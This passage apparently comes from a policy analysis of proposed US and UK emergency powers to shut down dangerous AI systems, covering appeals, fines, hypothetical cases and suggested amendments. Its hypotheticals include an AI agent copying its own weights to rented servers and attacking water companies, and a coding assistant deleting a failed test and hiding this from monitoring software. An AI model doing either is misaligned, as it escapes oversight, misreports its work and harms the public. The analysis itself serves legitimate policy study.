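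Orders have no expiry date, and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to lift one when the danger has passed.

### The appeal clock and the fines

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while it waits. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

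Counting silence as a refusal protects the company in one way, though it looks harsh. The D.C. Circuit generally won't hear a case from a company that is still waiting for an agency to reconsider the same decision, so without this rule the Secretary could keep a company out of court by never answering. The first appeal goes to the official who signed the order, which is a worse problem than the rule on silence. The text appears to let a company skip this appeal, and a well-advised company probably would.

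The bill sets no deadline for the court. It doesn't mention a stay either, so the court could presumably grant one under its ordinary powers. An appeals court usually works from the agency's own file and hears no witnesses, which makes it harder for a company to show that the Secretary got the facts wrong.

A company that disobeys an order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, so one that disobeys for ten days could owe $200 million. If it had also failed to maintain the required shutdown controls, a separate penalty of up to $2 million a day could bring the total to $220 million. The table shows the maximum for disobeying the order alone.

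| Days since the order | What happens | Maximum penalty so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Last chance to petition the Secretary | $40 million |
| 7 | The Secretary's time to answer a last-minute petition runs out | $140 million |
| 10 | | $200 million |
| 37 | The court rules on a stay, if the company sues on day 7 and the court takes 30 days, as it did with Anthropic | $740 million |
| 60 | Last chance to ask the court for review | $1.2 billion |

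Before the Secretary can collect any of this, the company must have notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Secretary must also consider how culpable the company was and whether it tried in good faith to comply. A court might excuse a company that had resisted an unlawful order, but the bill doesn't say so, and few companies would want to risk $200 million on that possibility.

The fixed maximum affects companies very differently depending on their revenue. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, $200 million is 40 per cent of that revenue. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its model takes in more each day than the $20 million daily fine, so it might lose less money by paying the fine than by obeying. Against the largest developers, the Secretary would do better to have the Attorney General ask a federal court for an injunction, because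 judges can punish people who disobey one.

### An official facing a real loss of control

Suppose a large developer's AI agent gains access to its own weights, copies them to rented servers and starts breaking into water companies' computers. At 10 p.m. on a Saturday, a water company calls CISA. The developer hasn't reported anything, and the bill gives it 15 days to do so.

The Secretary phones the two officials who must be consulted and signs an order by 11 p.m. The Secretary can act this quickly because the bill requires no hearing, second signature or written evidence. The law already requires the developer to have a way to shut the model down, so its engineers can stop the agent on their own systems by midnight. They must preserve the weights and the records of what the agent did, which investigators will need. They must also tell customers, so a hospital that depends on the model knows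 to switch to its backup.

But the copies on the rented servers keep running. The Secretary can give orders only to a "covered entity", and a small firm that rents out servers almost certainly isn't one. The firm may not even know what its customer is running. The bill therefore works quickly against the copies the developer controls but poorly against the ones that have escaped.

A second problem would arise if the developer's shutdown controls failed. Under the bill, a technical defect isn't a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception is reasonable for a late form or a broken reporting system, but applied to an emergency order, it could give a company a month to repair its shutdown controls.

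### An official punishing a critic

Suppose instead that an AI company's chief executive tells a Senate committee that a Homeland Security plan to scan travellers' messages is illegal. The Secretary's staff then look for a covered incident. They find that three months earlier the company's coding assistant deleted a failed test and hid the deletion from monitoring software, which is enough to qualify.

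The Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence both advise against an order, but the Homeland Security Secretary signs one anyway and shuts down the model for every customer. The company petitions the Homeland Security Secretary, who doesn't answer. On day 7 the company goes to court, which takes 30 days to grant a stay. If the company earns $10 billion a year from the model, obeying the order has cost it about $1 billion in revenue by then, and some of its customers have signed contracts elsewhere.

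The proportionality clause is the most likely to stop this. Shutting down a whole model over one deleted test isn't proportionate to the incident's nature, and a shutdown three months later is hardly immediate. A government lawyer would probably warn the Secretary of this beforehand. The duty to notify users also makes the order public, so journalists could connect it with the testimony.

A cleverer Secretary would suspend only the coding assistant "until the company demonstrates reliable behaviour", which sounds moderate and which a court might accept. Since the order has no end date, the Secretary can keep finding the company's evidence insufficient. If the company cooperates for the first 60 days in the hope of settling, it loses its right to have the D.C. Circuit review the order. If it then fixes the fault on day 70, it has no clear way under the bill to get the order lifted. This would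 probably be the most useful gap in the bill for a patient official.

### Replacement wording for the Act

Most of these problems have fixes that don't delay the first shutdown order.

| Problem | Replacement wording | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the department has to agree | An order lapses after 48 hours unless a federal judge confirms it. | None before the shutdown |
| The Secretary redefines who is covered | A rule that widens either definition takes effect 60 days after publication and does not apply to earlier incidents. | At least 60 days before an order can reach a newly covered company |
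| Accounts "at risk" of breaking terms of service | An order may suspend only accounts that someone used in the incident, and must describe that use. | Perhaps an hour to check the logs |
| The list of measures is open-ended | An order may require only the measures listed in this Act. It may not dictate a model's answers or require anyone to hand over its weights. | None, unless the emergency needs a measure that Congress didn't foresee |
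| The company receives no reasons | The order must identify the incident. Within six hours, the Secretary must give the evidence, explain why a milder measure would fail and state what will end the order. | A few minutes |
| The report to Congress has no deadline | The Secretary must report within seven days. | None |
| Orders never expire | An order expires after seven days unless the judge renews it on new evidence. | None at first, but a wrong decision would let the danger return |
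| The Secretary hears the first appeal | A company may go to court at any time while the order is in force, whether or not it has petitioned the Secretary. | None |
| The maximum fine ignores the company's size | The daily maximum is twice the company's average daily revenue from the system. Nobody owes a penalty for disobeying an unlawful order. | Large companies would obey sooner, but one that expects to win in court might wait |
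| Escaped copies | The Secretary may order anyone running a copy that the developer does not control to stop it. | Saves time |
| A 30-day excuse for defects | This exception does not apply to emergency orders. | Saves time |
| Officials can still use older laws | No official may use another law to restrict a covered system because it is dangerous. | Possibly severe if the danger falls outside the Act's trigger |

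The last change, barring the use of older laws, is the hardest to recommend by itself because, with the present trigger, officials could not act quickly on a dangerous jailbreak until someone had used it. Congress should make this change only if it also widens the trigger to cover serious threats. The order against escaped copies also needs a limit, because it can apply to companies that have done nothing wrong. The 48-hour confirmation by a judge should cover orders against these companies too.

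### The British amendments

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven MPs who supported Sobel's proposal, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, plus one independent. The campaign group ControlAI worked on the proposal with Sobel, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. ControlAI also supports the American bill. In the Lords, Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

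Both amendments would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems, rather than creating those powers directly. In Britain, ministers write regulations, and Parliament can usually approve or reject them but not amend them. Ministers would therefore settle many of the details of their own power. They would not have these powers in an emergency unless they had already made the regulations.

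A single minister would decide, without having to consult anyone. The only measure named for the initial direction is a shutdown, and neither amendment requires the shutdown to be necessary or proportionate. Directions have no expiry date. However, the British texts are better than the American bill on reporting. Within seven days the minister must give Parliament a report with reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both houses.

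In the case of the escaped agent, a British minister could do more than the American Secretary, because the minister could issue a direction to shut down the data centre where the copies are running. Operators would also have secure lines to the government and would have practised the procedure in regular exercises. But the minister couldn't suspend only the attacker's account, and shutting down the data centre could interrupt many other services.

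A minister who wanted to punish a critic would find it hard to meet the trigger, which requires a compromised network and a catastrophic risk, but both amendments contain an easier route. Operators commit an offence if they fail to meet the preparation rules, for example by missing an emergency exercise. Clement-Jones's version also applies the rules to AI providers and sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Regulations could let the minister close premises or turn off systems on a reasonable belief that such an offence "may be about to be committed", and that part of the text does not clearly require an emergency.

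Another oddity is that the right to apply to the High Court belongs to companies that the minister acts against over a suspected offence, but not to those that receive a shutdown direction. A company that obeys a direction would have to rely on judicial review, in which judges normally ask whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was right. In Clement-Jones's version, someone renumbered the subsections without correcting the references between them, so the clause on the High Court refers to the wrong paragraph. Judges would probably work out what it meant, but the reference should be corrected so that nobody has to argue about it during an emergency.

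Neither amendment clearly makes it an offence to disobey the shutdown direction itself. Ministers could add such an offence in the regulations, and the bill's general penalties might apply. Otherwise, an operator that had carried out every exercise perfectly could refuse to shut down and commit no offence under the clause.

#### Better wording in the same bill

The government has proposed separate powers in the same bill, with more safeguards. Under the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), a minister could order providers of essential services to stop using a particular supplier's product on national security grounds. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate. The minister would normally have to consult the supplier, publish a summary with reasons and report on these orders every year, with exceptions for national security.

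Ministers could make urgent regulations about who can receive such orders, but these would lapse after 28 days unless both houses approved them. An AI law shouldn't copy this time limit exactly. The 28 days exclude any period when either house is away for more than four days, so a summer break could add weeks. Ministers could also make new regulations after the old ones lapsed.

Clement-Jones also proposed an appeal for companies that receive penalties under the bill's national security powers. A tribunal would decide whether the penalty was right as well as whether it was lawful. It could appoint someone to represent the company in secret hearings, and the company wouldn't have to pay until the tribunal had decided. The same kind of appeal would improve his shutdown clause.

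| Problem | Replacement wording | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown is the only direction available, with no test of proportionality | The Secretary of State may direct the restriction, suspension or shutdown of a system, and must choose the least disruptive measure likely to control the risk. | Up to an hour to compare measures |
| No outside approval or expiry date | A direction lapses after 48 hours unless the High Court confirms it, and after each further seven days unless the court renews it. | None before the shutdown |
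| No special appeal against a direction | The operator, the AI provider or a customer may ask the High Court to decide whether the direction is justified. | None, because the direction stays in force meanwhile |
| Ministers can close premises over a missed exercise | They may do so only during an emergency, after the operator has refused a direction. | Minutes, to give the direction first |
| Disobeying a direction isn't clearly an offence | A person who disobeys a direction without reasonable excuse commits an offence. | Saves time |
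| The power depends on later regulations | The Secretary of State must lay draft regulations before Parliament within six months. | Saves time in an emergency |

#### The government's response

MPs debated Sobel's amendment on 16 June with a large group of other proposals, listed in the official record, Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They didn't add it to the bill, and MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) reports that the bill went to the Lords the next day. The amendment had little chance without the government's support. Another proposal, for a national strategy on dependence on foreign technology, lost that day by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

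The government rejected the idea again on 11 September, after Clement-Jones revived it in the Lords. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises the BBC, the main reason was that blocking a model in Britain would be futile while it stayed available elsewhere. That argument is weaker for a system running in a British data centre, the case Sobel's amendment covered.

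Some critics were more worried that a foreign government could cut off Britain's access to AI. During the June debate Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, pointed out that the US government had just withdrawn foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the Lords amendment but told ITPro, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that Britain should also buy more domestic technology. Civo would benefit from that, but a British shutdown law would indeed not help a hospital that lost its AI service because of an American order.

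The government rejected a kill switch, which could have been abused, but its proposed supplier orders may also be open to abuse. They could require banks and hospitals to stop using one company's AI model because of a national security risk that "could arise". The model would keep running, but its maker might lose many of its most important British customers. This is close to what the Pentagon did to Anthropic under American purchasing law, though the British version has more safeguards on paper.

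The government is also seeking more information about AI companies. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A consultation and regulations are to follow. Smith (2026) warns in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that what appears to be the same amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. This access, like that of supervisors inside companies, could help in a real emergency or help a minister find a pretext, so the regulations should limit what inspectors can pass to other departments.
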